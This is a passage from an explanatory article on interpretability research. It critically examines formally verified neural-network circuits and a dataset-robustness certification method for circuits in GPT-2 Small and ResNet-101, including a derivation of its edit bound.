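The tolerance δ is also fairly generous. The main tests on classifiers constrain only the logit of the correct answer, which may differ by up to 2, or up to 5 for traffic signs, so a circuit could pass and still choose a different answer. When the researchers limited the difference in every logit to 4 on the digit task, only 6.0% of the sample-based circuits passed, and the verified ones needed 28.1 neurons.

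Hadad and colleagues also study when a circuit is truly minimal. Suppose the output is v₁ XOR v₂ XOR v₃, where v₂ and v₃ are always equal. Removing any single component changes the output on some inputs, but removing v₂ and v₃ together does not, because they cancel. A search that tries one removal at a time would therefore keep all three.

The researchers prove that this cannot happen if adding components never makes a faithful circuit unfaithful. They also prove that requiring both kinds of robustness guarantees that property, provided that the patching region includes the input region and that activations from different inputs can always occur together. The last condition is restrictive, and it fails in the earlier example with h₁ = x₁x₂ and h₂ = x₁, where the inputs are 0 or 1. There, h₁ can be 1 and h₂ can be 0, but never on the same input.

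Even a minimal circuit that satisfies both guarantees can omit a backup, as with the OR gates described earlier. Scale is also an obstacle, because exact verification of ReLU networks is NP-hard and the time it takes can grow exponentially with their size. The digit network has only 10,479 parameters.

### Circuits that survive changes to the dataset

In *Certified Circuits*, Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) work with much larger models, including GPT-2 Small and the image classifier ResNet-101. Their guarantee is about whether a search would choose the same components if the set of example inputs changed slightly.

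They run an existing search 1,000 times, each time deleting every example with probability p. A component is in the certified circuit if more than a share τ of the runs select it, and certified as out if more than that share reject it. Otherwise the method abstains and leaves it out. With 99.9% confidence, the decisions on certified components then hold for any dataset that differs by at most r additions, deletions or substitutions, where

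r = log(1.5 − τ) / log p, rounded down

To derive the formula, suppose someone substitutes r examples. With probability pʳ, a run deletes all of them and so gives the same result on the old and new datasets. The share of runs that select a component can therefore change by at most 1 − pʳ. If that share started above τ, it stays above one half as long as τ − (1 − pʳ) ≥ ½, and solving for r gives the formula.

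This argument shows that the edit cannot turn a certified "in" into a certified "out". That is slightly weaker than the guarantee Anani and colleagues state, which is that the decision itself stays the same. With their settings for images, p = 0.6 and τ = 0.95, r is 1. One substitution could lower the share from 0.96 to 0.56. The component would still have a majority, but the method would abstain because the share is below 0.95.

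Larger values of r require deleting more of the data in each run. Anani and colleagues report certificates for up to 59 edits, which by the formula require deleting at least 98.8% of the examples on average. Deleting that much works only with a large dataset.

Stability does not imply faithfulness, because a search that ignored the examples and always returned the same ten components would get a perfect certificate. The researchers therefore also tested whether the circuits could do the task. On the IOI task in GPT-2 Small, the certified circuit reached 100% accuracy with 12.9% of the model's connections, while the ordinary search needed 30%.

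On images, the certified circuits in ResNet-101 were 95% accurate, compared with 83% for ordinary circuits and 78% for the full model. On a set of unusually difficult photographs, the certified circuits scored 94% and the full model 7%. Anani and colleagues take this as evidence that the circuits capture the concept and discard misleading cues.

But they tested each circuit only on images of its own class, so a circuit that labeled every image "crocodile" would score 100% on crocodiles. A circuit that gets 94% right where the model gets 7% right may be a better crocodile detector, but it behaves too differently from the model to explain why the model fails on those photographs.
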